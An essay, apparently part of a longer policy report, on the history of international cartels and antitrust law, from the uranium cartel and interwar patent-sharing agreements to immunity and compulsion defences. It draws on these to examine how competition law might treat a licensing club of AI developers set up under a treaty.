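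The governments of Australia, Canada, South Africa and Britain filed briefs arguing that the case did not belong in an American court. The appeals court upheld the judgment and the asset freeze in February 1980. It reasoned that American law reaches agreements made abroad if the parties intend them to affect American commerce. It also noted that no one claimed the governments had ordered the defaulters' conduct, which might have been a defence. Canada had ordered Rio Algom, at the company's request, to keep to its export quota and prices, but Rio Algom was one of the nine defendants that had stayed away from court.

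Westinghouse had won against nine defendants, but the court ruled that it could not collect damages from them until it had either proved its case against the other twenty or dropped its claims against them. The trial judge also had not yet decided whether Westinghouse could claim damages at all, because plaintiffs generally had to have bought directly from the price-fixers. These uncertainties gave both sides reasons to settle. By April 1981, according to Multinational Monitor's *Westinghouse Suit* (1981), 24 of the 29 defendants had settled or seen the charges against them dropped. Queensland Mines was the only foreign company left, and it still refused to recognise the court.

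These defendants settled before trial, so the court never tested Westinghouse's account of the price rise against theirs. The default judgment is not evidence about prices either, because it rested on the other defendants' failure to appear.

### Governments protect the records

In September 1976, days after the Canadian press reported on the U.S. Justice Department's inquiry, Canada made it a crime to release information about uranium marketing from 1972 to 1975. The regulation covered conversations as well as documents and carried a penalty of up to five years in prison. The energy minister defended it as a matter of sovereignty, saying that the American subpoenas sought records of activities the government had approved. The government relaxed the regulation in October 1977 after protests from civil liberties groups and others.

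The secrecy also hurt Gulf Oil, a member of the cartel. Gulf needed documents that its Canadian affiliates held, but the Supreme Court of Canada cited government policy and refused to help it get them (*Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gulf Canada Ltd*, 1980). Gulf had joined the cartel under pressure from the Canadian government, whose secrecy rule then kept it from using its affiliates' files in an American court.

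British judges reached a similar result. Westinghouse and the Justice Department wanted testimony from seven senior RTZ officials, and a British appeals court at first ordered them to give it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that order.

Britain and Australia also passed blocking statutes, which let a government forbid people from giving evidence to a foreign court. Australia enacted one in 1976, and a 1979 law let its government stop Australian courts from enforcing foreign antitrust judgments. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 went further by letting a British company that had paid triple damages abroad sue to recover the part above the plaintiff's actual loss.

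In the American criminal case, the Justice Department decided against felony charges, and Gulf paid a $40,000 fine for a misdemeanour in 1978. According to press reports that Stewart cites, Canadian officials had threatened to hold up a natural gas pipeline over the investigation.

Canada then prosecuted the cartel it had organised. In July 1981, according to the Canadian Competition Policy Record's *Uranium Firms Charged*, the authorities charged Denison, Gulf Minerals, Rio Algom, Uranerz and the state-owned Eldorado and Uranium Canada with conspiring to lessen competition. The two state companies argued that the competition statute did not apply to them. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Eldorado Nuclear Ltd* (1983), five of the seven judges agreed, because the statute did not expressly bind the Crown (the state) and both companies were Crown agents that had acted within their authority.

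Two judges would have let the case against Eldorado go ahead. Cabinet had to approve everything Uranium Canada did, but Eldorado could produce and sell uranium without government direction, much like a private company. The majority's rule therefore protected a state company even for decisions it made on its own and left only the four private companies open to trial.

An AI treaty could create the same imbalance if governments owned, directed or protected some of the licensees. These licensees' home courts might not apply to them a competition rule written for companies in general, so the treaty would have to cover them explicitly.

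It would also have to secure evidence before any dispute began. Outsiders knew early that the uranium producers were meeting. Newspapers reported the first Paris talks in February 1972, and executives of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned American utility, heard of the cartel that year and dismissed it as ineffective. The trade press also reported the prices the producers set. The leaked papers added the members' own records of what they had agreed, and once American investigators asked for more, governments blocked access to the files. Licensed AI developers could file the minutes of their joint meetings with competition authorities in several member countries as they went along, so that no single government could later withhold the only copy.

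## Interwar cartels that divided the world through patents and shared technology

Between the two world wars, some of the largest chemical and electrical companies divided markets through contracts to share inventions, whereas the uranium producers ran their cartel with minimum prices, quotas and a secretariat. The contracts could pass for ordinary technical cooperation because a patent owner may lawfully keep an invention to itself or license it for one country only.

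Suppose an American company and a British one both make the same unpatented dye. The American company finds a cheaper way to make it and gives the British company an exclusive licence to use the method in the British Empire, so even the American company cannot use it for sales there. The British company gives the American one the same rights to its own methods in the United States. Each may still sell dye made the old way in the other's territory, but each improvement makes that dye less competitive, until it is no longer worth selling. If the contract also covers future inventions, each new one extends the division of territories. The companies never need to discuss prices, because each can set its own at home without competition from the other. If neither may license a third company without the other's consent, either can also keep outsiders from using the methods.

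A contract like this is also easier to sustain than a price agreement, because a shipment into a partner's home country is easier to notice than a secret discount. In the cartel model, two firms can sustain a cartel at any interest rate up to 100% per period.

### ICI and DuPont

The agreement between Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and the American company DuPont grew out of an open cartel. The U.S. district court decision in *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries* (S.D.N.Y. 1951) traces it to 1897, when American and European explosives makers, including DuPont and a predecessor of ICI, gave each other exclusive territories for high explosives. They cancelled that agreement in 1906 because they recognised it was illegal, and a year later signed another to exchange patents and secret processes. The new agreement kept the same territories and made each side pay the other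 half of any growth in its profits above a normal return, so neither had a reason to take the other's customers. DuPont's lawyers had it cancelled in 1913, and later versions left out the profit sharing. In 1923 Sir Harry McGowan, who later chaired ICI, called the version then in force "a camouflage".

The 1929 agreement between DuPont and ICI ran for ten years and covered most of what they made, from paints and dyes to fertilisers. DuPont's exclusive territory was North and Central America, apart from Canada, Newfoundland and the British possessions. ICI's was the British Empire, apart from Canada and Newfoundland. Each company had to license its inventions to the other, on request, for the other's territory, including secret processes and anything it came to own during the agreement. In the rest of the world, both could use the shared inventions.

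Under the draft that negotiators wrote in London, each company would leave the other's territory once the other could take over its business there. DuPont's lawyers rewrote this so that withdrawal depended on a licence, but company documents described DuPont as "morally bound by the London Draft".

The companies said they wanted each other's technology and had divided territories only so that nobody would face competition from its own inventions. The court found that this explained only half of the restriction. The licences also stopped an inventor from using its own invention in the other company's territory, which did not protect the inventor. The companies removed this part of the restriction in 1934 for legal reasons, but the court found no sign that anything changed in practice.

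The dye trade in India, part of ICI's territory, is better evidence. DuPont had kept selling there to put pressure on IG Farben, the German chemical group, in one of IG's main export markets. In 1931 DuPont gave the Indian business to ICI, and ICI gave DuPont its own American dye-selling company. The court found that the exchange of licences played no part in DuPont's withdrawal.

ICI and DuPont privately agreed that their inventions were worth about the same, but DuPont's lawyers wanted a payment on record. ICI's negotiator wrote that they were looking for "a thoroughly equitable reason for passing money". They settled on $125,000 for DuPont, based on the sales of rubber chemicals it would lose in British territory, and reported the sum as the difference in value between the two sets of inventions. Three later valuations covered more than 1,800 items. Two favoured DuPont and one favoured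 ICI, and the net balance for everything exchanged up to 1944 was only $25,033 in DuPont's favour. DuPont used about 7.7 percent of the patents it obtained from ICI, and ICI used about 15 percent of those it obtained from DuPont, but even an unused licence could keep the company that granted it out of the other's territory.

Some of the court's reasoning is open to question. At one point it treated a written denial of any market division as a sign of guilt, but by that standard an innocent company could not safely deny anything. Still, the Indian exchange and the invented payment would support the verdict without this inference.

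### Standard Oil and IG Farben

Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest American oil company, and IG Farben divided markets by industry rather than by country. IG had developed a way to make petrol from coal, which could either threaten or benefit an oil company. In November 1929 IG gave Standard control of the process outside Germany in return for Standard shares worth about $35 million. Standard agreed to stay out of the chemical industry, and IG agreed to stay out of the oil industry outside Germany. A jointly owned company, Jasco, would handle new processes that fell between the two industries.

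Synthetic rubber overlapped both companies' fields, because manufacturers could make its main ingredient, butadiene, from either coal or oil. IG had Buna rubber, and Standard developed butyl rubber. In 1938 Standard gave IG its technical information on butyl, but the German government would not let IG share its Buna know-how. While it waited, Standard put off American companies that wanted to make Buna. Weeks after war broke out in 1939, the two companies met in The Hague and redivided their joint patents by territory. Standard took the United States and the British and French empires, but still did not get the Buna know-how.

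Early in 1942 Japan captured most of the plantations that supplied American rubber. Thurman Arnold, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a Senate committee that the cartel was the main cause of the country's synthetic rubber shortage. Standard denied this, but it accepted a court order requiring it to license the patents royalty-free during the war.

Arnold was probably right that the agreement delayed American work on Buna. Standard had to rely on a partner whose government was preparing for war, and discouraged other companies that might have developed their own methods. But natural rubber was much cheaper before the war, so few companies would have built large plants without public money, and the American government had planned only a small programme. Once the government paid for the plants, American output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons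 in 1944. Output could hardly have risen so fast if missing know-how had been the main obstacle. The agreement probably deprived the country of some years of small-scale experience, but did not prevent it from building an industry.

Companies can restrict competition by dividing up industries as much as by dividing up countries. *Regulation of Business*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes a group of machine tool makers that put their patents into a jointly owned company. Each had to hand over its improvements and keep to its own field of use. In 1955 a federal court in Michigan found this arrangement an unlawful restraint of trade.

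### General Electric and Krupp

Tungsten carbide is a very hard material used for cutting metal and drawing wire. Krupp, the German steel and arms company, sold it as Widia. An engineer from General Electric (GE) saw the material in Germany in 1925 and brought a small piece home, and by 1928 GE was making substantial amounts for its own use. That November Krupp assigned its present and future American patents in the field to GE. GE would set prices in the United States, and Krupp would follow them on its exports there. GE, its licensees and Krupp would pay $5 into a fund for every pound they sold in the country, and Krupp would receive two-thirds of what remained after legal costs.

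According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. General Electric Co* (1948), GE first sold tungsten carbide at $453 a pound, or $1 a gram. On GE's own evidence, that was 8 to 17 times the production cost of 6 to 12 cents a gram. This ratio is more reliable than the common claim that the American price rose from about $50 a pound to more than $400, because the starting price is uncertain. In August 1928 Krupp quoted an American dealer about 10 cents a gram, or $45 a pound, but the court found that the trial had not clearly established what Krupp's material sold for in the United States before the agreement.

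Krupp complained about these prices because they hurt its exports, and it suspected GE of trying to keep Krupp's material out of the market until GE was ready to supply it. But the contract let GE set the prices.

Unlike ICI and DuPont, GE used a price list. Its subsidiary Carboloy issued a manual setting minimum prices for most finished tools as well as for the carbide, which made up a third to a half of a tool's cost. A jointly funded bureau fined sellers, sometimes including Carboloy itself, for undercutting.

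Newcomers could get licences, but on terms that kept them small. In 1932 a German inventor named Schwarzkopf brought to the United States a carbide that was better than Carboloy's for light cuts on steel. Carboloy threatened to sue, then gave him a licence limited to materials with at least 16 percent titanium or similar metals, and obtained rights to his inventions. Another licensee, Eisler, could make no more than 5 percent of American output or 750 pounds a year, whichever was greater.

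Krupp's two American dealers were harder to control. One of them, Morris Simons, often sold below the manual's prices and was estimated in 1937 to sell three to four times as many wire-drawing dies as Carboloy. Under a 1936 agreement, Krupp would stop exporting to the United States and Canada, and GE would stay out of the rest of the world. Carboloy then bought out Simons for nearly $1 million and the other dealer for about $300,000. GE's Zay Jeffries, a defendant, testified that, as far as he knew, nearly all of the $300,000 paid for a promise not to compete.

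The patents behind this arrangement were weak. GE and Carboloy sued several competitors but dropped or settled the suits, or delayed them because other cases were pending. The first court to rule on the main patents, in Michigan in 1940, held them invalid, after GE's group had used them to control the industry for twelve years. In 1948, seven years after the indictment, the New York court found all the defendants before it guilty on every count.

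### The 1,000-hour light bulb

The leading light bulb makers formed the Phoebus cartel in 1924. Its members included Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, and GE was linked to it through foreign companies in which it held shares. The members divided sales by territory and agreed that a standard household bulb should last 1,000 hours. They tested each other's bulbs and fined any member whose bulbs lasted much longer or shorter than that. Average bulb life fell from about 1,800 hours in 1926 to about 1,200 by 1934.

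Their engineers had a serious defence of the 1,000-hour bulb life. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner. By a standard rule of thumb, running a bulb at 5 percent lower voltage nearly doubles its life but gives about 10 percent less light per unit of electricity. If a bulb costs 20 cents and uses $3 of electricity in 1,000 hours, extending its life this way saves about 10 cents on bulbs but adds about 30 cents to the electricity bill for the same light. A British government inquiry in 1951 accepted that 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise.

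This is a good reason to sell a 1,000-hour bulb, but not to fine a company for selling a 2,000-hour one to people whose lamps are hard to reach. The agreement took that choice away from buyers and made them buy more bulbs.

### How much trade the cartels covered

Historians often say that cartels covered about 40 percent of world trade in the 1930s, with estimates ranging from about 30 to 50 percent. These rough figures tend to count all trade in a product even if an agreement covered only part of it, was weak, or lasted only a year or two, and some include commodity schemes that governments ran openly. Counting secret agreements would raise the estimates.

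The measure also works badly for the cartels in this section. If two companies would each have exported $10 million of chemicals to the other's country, an agreement to stay out of each other's markets removes $20 million from both the total trade statistics and the cartel's share. The estimates are good evidence that cartels were a normal way to do business, but they do not measure how much harm the cartels did.

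### What American courts ordered

From the late 1930s Arnold's division prosecuted many companies for technology agreements. Ordering the companies only to end the agreements would have left them with the patents they had used to divide markets, so judges began to order them to license their patents to anyone who asked.

The hardest question was whether patent owners should still be paid. In a 1945 case about a glass machinery patent pool, the Supreme Court refused to allow royalty-free licences, which it saw as close to confiscation, but allowed compulsory licences at reasonable royalties.

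Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about titanium pigments, which whiten paint. National Lead, DuPont and foreign companies had divided the world much as DuPont and ICI had. The decree published by the U.S. Department of Justice names companies in Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Italy and Japan. The Court noted that nobody had tested any of the hundreds of patents in court. Their number made them harder to challenge, because a challenger that defeated one would still face the rest.

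A newcomer may need manufacturing know-how, such as temperatures and timings, as well as a patent licence. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore upheld an order requiring the companies to give licensees written information on their methods, at a reasonable charge, for three years. It refused to break up the companies without more evidence that this was needed and feasible.

In *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries* (1952), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set the remedy for ICI and DuPont. The judge ordered reasonable-royalty licences on existing American patents for products that both companies made, or that either made along with one of their joint companies abroad. The government wanted royalty-free licences for nylon, but he thought they would destroy the patents' value and that he had no authority to order them. He also excluded most inventions made after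 June 1950 from compulsory licensing, to avoid discouraging DuPont's research, on which it spent about $45 million a year. DuPont had to report every year for five years on its efforts to increase its foreign trade.

A year later a court in New Jersey went further and made GE give up its existing lamp patents to the public. The 1956 antitrust decree against AT&T, the American telephone company, also made existing patents available without royalties.

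Evidence from an earlier episode gives little support to the judge's worry about research, though the worry is reasonable. During the First World War, the American government seized German-owned patents and licensed them to American companies. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors later patented about 20 percent more in the affected areas of chemistry. Moser, Joerg Baten and Nicola Bianchi later found that the German companies whose patents had been licensed also patented more afterward. But this was a single wartime seizure, and companies that expected to lose every future patent might well behave differently.

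### Did the cartels spread technology?

Some business historians, such as Jeffrey Fear and Harm Schröter, view cartels more favorably than American prosecutors did. They argue that cartels could help companies exchange technology, and that a stable market made it safer to invest in expensive plants. The history of the titanium pigment industry seems to support them. Its worldwide agreements began in 1920, and by 1940 American production was over 100,000 tons a year.

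But growth under a cartel does not mean that the cartel caused it. The 1952 opinion found no evidence that ICI's and DuPont's patents resulted from their agreement. DuPont developed nylon in secret and told ICI about it only in 1937. ICI developed the plastic polythene by itself. DuPont began making polythene in 1942 because the American government requested it for radar, so the war probably explains that transfer better than the cartel does.

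Neoprene, DuPont's synthetic rubber, is the clearest counter-example. DuPont told ICI about it in 1931 and then waited years for ICI to decide whether to take a British licence. ICI sold the rubber as DuPont's agent, signed a licence in 1941 and gave it up in 1946 without making any neoprene. British customers could buy neoprene, but no other British company could take the licence while DuPont kept it open for ICI.

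GE was already making tungsten carbide before it signed with Krupp, so the agreement did not bring the technology to the United States, and GE's high prices probably slowed its spread to other companies. The argument that cartels encouraged investment is stronger. Nylon required about $45 million in research and $196.8 million in plant, and DuPont might have hesitated to spend that much without some protection from competitors. But its own patents protected nylon from copying without any promise to stay out of ICI's markets.

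### Sharing and dividing in a licensing club

A licensing club of AI developers could use the same channels as these companies. Its members would share safety research, and might license each other's methods. Rules about where a model may be deployed could divide customers by country. Each channel has a legitimate use:

| Channel | Sharing | Dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Test methods and warnings go to any developer that can keep them secure | Members alone get them, or must stay out of each other's business in return |
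| Cross-licences | Every developer can use a method anywhere, for a fee based on its value | A licence keeps its owner out of a country or a type of product |
| Deployment rules | A government bars any model that fails a published test | Developers agree on who will serve which country |

In 1951 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the companies could have had the benefits of sharing technology without dividing up territories. AI developers could likewise warn each other about a dangerous fault without any of them leaving a market. The car makers' later cross-licence on exhaust controls raises a harder problem, because sharing an invention can remove the reward for inventing it first.

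In a 1929 internal letter, a DuPont dye manager wrote that the explosives agreement was attractive because few important competitors stood outside it, and that a similar agreement on dyes would be worth much less because of German competitors. Shared technology would be useful whether or not outsiders competed, so he was valuing the division of territory. As another test, regulators could ask licensed AI developers whether they would still want an agreement if newcomers could join it on equal terms.

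A safety purpose alone would not make an agreement lawful. The same court held that a legitimate aim does not excuse an agreement that also has a major illegal aim, and in 1952 it added that an act one company may lawfully choose alone can become unlawful when competitors agree on it. An AI developer can decide by itself not to sell in a country whose security it distrusts. If it does so in return for a competitor's promise to stay out of another country, the two have divided a market.

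AI developers would have one reason for secrecy that the chemical companies lacked. Research on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, so a club could not publish everything. It could restrict such research to organisations that meet a security standard, including licence applicants, but should not make club membership the condition. The greatest danger would be a safety method that the regulator requires and only existing members know how to use, because a newcomer could fail the test for lack of access. Under a remedy like the order in the titanium case, owners of a required method would have to license it at a reasonable royalty and supply the written know-how.

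## When a government stands behind the cartel: what antitrust courts can reach

Nine foreign defendants in the uranium litigation lost because they did not appear in court. A state-backed licensee, meaning a licensed developer that a government owns, directs or protects, would do better to appear, because it could raise several defences before the court considered its pricing. It could claim that American law does not cover the harm, that it shares its government's immunity, that the case would require the court to judge a foreign government's acts, that its government ordered the conduct, or that the court should defer to another country's law.

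### Harm at home and harm abroad

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, covers trade with foreign nations. The judges in the uranium case used the effects doctrine to apply it to agreements made abroad. The doctrine dates from a 1945 ruling on an aluminium cartel and requires both an intended and an actual effect on the American market.

Congress set limits on the doctrine in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. For foreign commerce other than imports, the Sherman Act applies only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce and that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim. Imports stay under the older, looser rule. A foreign developer that sells model access to an American business is probably importing a service, so American customers of a licensing club should have little trouble at this stage showing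 that the Sherman Act applies.

Foreign customers of a worldwide cartel may be unable to sue it in American courts. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), companies from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued a worldwide vitamin cartel in an American court over vitamins they had bought abroad. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue there if their losses were independent of the cartel's effect on American prices. The companies then argued that their losses did depend on American prices, because traders would have shipped cheap American vitamins overseas if the cartel had not kept those prices high too. An appeals court accepted that this might be true, but held that the link was too indirect. Access to AI is easier to resell across borders than vitamins are, so the economic link would be stronger, but a court might still find it too indirect.

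This limit weakens deterrence. Suppose a licensing club overcharges its customers by $1 billion worldwide, and Americans bear 30 percent of that. Triple damages would be $900 million, so the club would keep $100 million even if every American victim sued and won. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the top of the usual published range, expected damages fall to $300 million. Fines and lawsuits in other countries would have to make up the difference.

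### When the defendant is a state

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a foreign state is immune from lawsuits in American courts unless an exception applies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that a company shares this immunity only if the state itself owns a majority of its shares. A developer in which a government holds only a minority stake does not qualify, and neither does the subsidiary of a state-owned company.

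The most important exception covers commercial activity. Under the Act, judges must classify an activity by its nature, not its purpose, but the result still depends on how a judge describes the activity. In December 1978 an American labour union, the International Association of Machinists, sued the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and its 13 member states over the price of oil. The states refused to recognise the court. The judge still heard experts and a full day of legal argument, because the Act bars a court from ruling against an absent state without satisfactory evidence.

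The union argued that the states were fixing prices, which private companies also do. The judge said they were setting the terms on which oil could leave their territory, which only a government can do, and he found them immune. He added that a foreign state was not a "person" whom the Sherman Act could bind.

According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, Antonin Scalia argued for this description of the activity when he was a law professor, in a brief for an Indonesian business group. He later wrote the Supreme Court opinion that undercut it. Argentina had defaulted on bonds it issued to stabilise its currency. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Court held that issuing the bonds was commercial because private companies issue bonds too, and that Argentina's reason for issuing them was irrelevant. On the blog's reading, limiting oil production would now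 count as commercial for the same reason.

Under this test, a state-owned AI developer would be engaging in commercial activity if it sold subscriptions or agreed with competitors on what to charge. Granting or refusing a licence would not be commercial, because no private company can do that. The hard case is a ministry that tells a developer it owns to train fewer models, because it could be acting as a regulator or as a shareholder. If it never puts the instruction in writing, a court may be unable to tell which.

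Antitrust law might not apply at all to a developer run by the American government. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the U.S. Postal Service was part of the government and that antitrust law did not apply to it. The ruling resembles the Canadian rule that protected Eldorado Nuclear, and it would matter for Belfield's single allied project if a federal agency ran it.

### Judging another government's acts

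The union appealed. In *International Association of Machinists v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries* (1981), the Ninth Circuit avoided the immunity question and relied on the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge what a foreign government does within its own territory. Unlike immunity, this defence is open to private companies.

The judges reasoned that an injunction would in effect order foreign countries to change how they used their own natural resources, and that a ruling in OPEC's favour would strengthen its bargaining position against American diplomats. They also found no international consensus against cartels. That finding is harder to defend now that more than a hundred countries have competition laws, although many of those laws exempt the state's own actions.

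Scalia narrowed this doctrine too. In *W.S. Kirkpatrick v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990), a company that had lost a Nigerian government contract accused the winner of bribery. The winner replied that the case would embarrass Nigeria. The Supreme Court held that embarrassment was no defence, and that the doctrine applies only when a court has to decide whether a foreign government's act is valid. In an antitrust lawsuit, a court has to decide whether OPEC's members broke American law, which is a separate question from whether their production quotas are valid. The Transnational Litigation Blog notes that a federal appeals court used this distinction to reject the defence in an antitrust case involving the Haitian government.

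Yet the next major OPEC case also failed. American petrol retailers sued several oil companies, including Venezuelan-owned Citgo and subsidiaries of Saudi Aramco, for helping OPEC to raise prices. The departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Justice urged the court to dismiss the case, warning that it could disrupt oil imports and damage cooperation against terrorism. In *Spectrum Stores Inc v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011), the Fifth Circuit held that the Constitution leaves such disputes to the president and Congress, a rule known as the political question doctrine. It relied on the act of state doctrine as an alternative ground.

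Not all the companies belonged to states. Lukoil was a privately owned Russian company, and Shell owned half of another defendant, Motiva. These two escaped too, because the judges read the complaints as an attack on an agreement among governments that the companies had helped to carry out. The retailers asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that a court could decide the case without invalidating any government's act. The Court declined on October 3, 2011, as SCOTUSblog's *Spectrum Stores, Inc. v. Citgo Petroleum Corp* records. I think the retailers had the better reading of *Kirkpatrick*, but the ruling stands, and its reasoning about national security would also apply to an AI treaty.

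A treaty limit on training would resemble an oil quota, since each government would control what happened in its own data centres, but an agreement on prices for American customers would not. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the act of state doctrine covers only acts that a government can complete within its own territory. The retailers had also accused the companies of restricting refining, partly within the United States, but gave almost no details, so the court treated this as a side issue. Customers of a licensing club would therefore have a better chance if they showed a specific agreement about sales, separate from any treaty limit on training.

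Members of Congress have tried since 2000 to overturn these results through the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act, or NOPEC, but no version has become law. Oil & Gas 360's *Congress Resuscitates NOPEC Bill* reports that the House passed versions by 345 votes to 72 in 2007 and 324 to 84 in 2008, and that President George W. Bush threatened a veto. *Anti-OPEC Legislation Advances in Senate* (Amato, 2022) reports that a Senate committee approved another version in May 2022.

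The U.S. Senate's *No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act of 2023* (2023) would stop courts from dismissing an oil cartel case on act of state, compulsion or political question grounds, and would remove sovereign immunity. Only the attorney general could sue, which would leave the decision to the executive branch, which had long preferred diplomacy. The Fifth Circuit counted the same limit in an earlier version of the bill against the retailers, as evidence that Congress did not want private lawsuits against OPEC. In a letter opposing the 2023 bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that existing law already allows antitrust cases over states' commercial activity.

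### When the government says it gave the order

A private company can plead foreign sovereign compulsion, the defence that its own government ordered it to do what American law forbids. A federal court in Delaware accepted this defence in 1970 from oil companies that Venezuela had barred from supplying a particular refiner. The American antitrust agencies recognise it only if refusing the order would have brought penal or other severe sanctions.

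The Chinese vitamin C litigation tested how a court should decide whether a government ordered a cartel's conduct. American buyers sued four Chinese exporters in 2005 for fixing prices and restricting supply. A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Takes A Second Look At Chinese Vitamin C Price-fixing Case* (2021) says there was no real dispute about the price-fixing. The exporters said Chinese law required it, and China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in the Chinese government's first appearance in an American court.

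The evidence was mixed. Customs would clear an export only if a trade body had stamped the contract to confirm that the price was not below a minimum. But the exporters agreed on that minimum among themselves at the trade body's meetings. China had also told the World Trade Organization that it gave up export administration of vitamin C at the end of 2001. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) discusses this contradiction.

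The trial court rejected the exporters' defences. All the defendants settled except Hebei Welcome and its parent company, which lost before a jury in 2013. The judge tripled the damages and entered a judgment of about $148 million.

The Second Circuit threw out the case in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2016) because it treated the ministry's statement about Chinese law as conclusive. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, the Supreme Court held that a court should give a foreign government's account of its law respectful consideration but does not have to accept it. Judges can ask how clear and well supported the account is, and whether it matches what the government has said elsewhere.

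The appeals court then examined Chinese law for itself and reached the same result. On August 10, 2021, it ruled two to one that Chinese law had required the price-fixing, and ordered the case dismissed on grounds of international comity, the practice of limiting one country's law out of respect for another's. A court first looks for a true conflict, in which the defendant could not obey both countries' laws. The Supreme Court had found none in a 1993 case against London reinsurers, because British law allowed their conduct but did not require it.

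If there is a true conflict, the court weighs it with other factors. Vinson & Elkins' *Had Enough Vitamin C?* describes a ten-factor test that includes whether a treaty has addressed the issue and the views of the American executive branch, which could decide the outcome. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) points out that the court did not require the exporters to show that they would have faced sanctions for disobeying. Comity is therefore easier to use than the compulsion defence, because a company that cannot prove it faced punishment may still win.

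*Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham University law journal, calls the ruling a grave precedent for American plaintiffs. This is a serious criticism, because a government can now protect its exporters by adopting a rule and explaining it to an American judge. But if the rule did bind the exporters, the alternative was to punish them for obeying Chinese law. The weak point is the trade body's stamp, because Chinese law, as the court read it, required the exporters to agree on a minimum price but left them to choose it. They could therefore defend whatever price they chose as legally required.

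### Cover under American law

If an American state had run the same scheme, its companies would probably have lost. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court let California make raisin growers hold back part of their crop, reasoning that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court set two conditions for private companies to receive this protection. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California's wine-pricing scheme failed the second condition because the state enforced the resale prices that producers chose but neither set nor reviewed them.

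The Court applied that condition to regulators in 2015. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, and the board had sent dozens of letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the industry needs supervision, just as a private group does. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review them. A state AI licensing board controlled by employees of licensed developers would face the same requirement.

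This protection, known as state-action immunity, does not extend to a treaty, because it rests on the states' position within the American federation. Congress can change its own antitrust law, so a federal licensing scheme needs Congress to exempt it, and approval from federal officials is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if federal employees had tacitly approved their plan to raise petrol prices.

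Congress can write an exemption into a statute, as it did for airline agreements approved by the Civil Aeronautics Board. Courts can also infer one, which lawyers call implied immunity. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of colluding to make buyers of newly issued shares pay extra, for instance by promising to buy more later at higher prices. The Supreme Court barred the suit, for four reasons:

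- Securities law gave a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the power to supervise the conduct.
- The regulator was using that power.
- Antitrust courts and the regulator might give the banks conflicting instructions.
- The conduct was at the centre of what securities law regulates.

The Court reached this result even assuming that the regulator had forbidden the conduct. It feared that juries across the country would punish lawful cooperation that looked similar. A federal AI regulator that supervised joint safety work could therefore displace antitrust law in that area without Congress saying so. Congress can prevent this with a savings clause, which states that the new law leaves the antitrust laws intact. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 contains one, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that it ruled out implied immunity.

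### The European position

EU competition law applies to any organisation that engages in economic activity, whoever owns it. The European Commission pursued Gazprom, which the Russian state controls, over the division of gas markets in central and eastern Europe, and in 2018 made Gazprom's promises to change binding. Russia had responded to the investigation with a decree restricting what companies like Gazprom could tell foreign authorities, much as other governments did in the uranium dispute.

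The EU has its own compulsion defence. In the *Ladbroke Racing* judgment of 1997, the Court of Justice held that the competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative. If national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, the company is not liable. The defence does not cover conduct that the state only encouraged, or that a regulator approved when the company could have acted otherwise.

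This defence can also expire. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the court held that a national competition authority must refuse to apply a law that compels a cartel contrary to EU law. The companies cannot be punished for their past conduct, but they become liable if they continue after the authority's decision is final.

The leading cases on this defence concern EU countries' own laws, and it is less certain how far an order from a foreign government would help. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters invoked a statute that exempted export cartels from American antitrust law. The court answered that the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so American and European law did not conflict.

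### Five licensees

Suppose five licensees sell model access to businesses in the United States and Europe. At a treaty meeting they agree to train half as many new models next year and to charge businesses the same minimum price. The first is majority-owned by a foreign government. The second is a private foreign company whose government has passed a law ordering the training cut. The third is a private foreign company, and a ministry of its government has encouraged both agreements but ordered neither. The fourth is American, and a federal statute lets a regulator approve and supervise joint limits on training. The fifth is a private company with no government backing.

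| Licensee | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned | Price agreement: probably yes, as commercial activity. Training cut: doubtful if the government decided it | Yes, for both |
| Ordered to cut | Price agreement: yes. Training cut: probably not | Price agreement: yes. Training cut: no if an EU country gave the order and it still stands; uncertain if another country did |
| Only encouraged | Yes, for both | Yes, for both, perhaps with a smaller fine |
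| Under a federal statute | Price agreement: yes, unless the statute covers prices. Training cut: probably not, if the regulator does its job | Yes, for both, if the statute only permits the cut |
| No cover | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |

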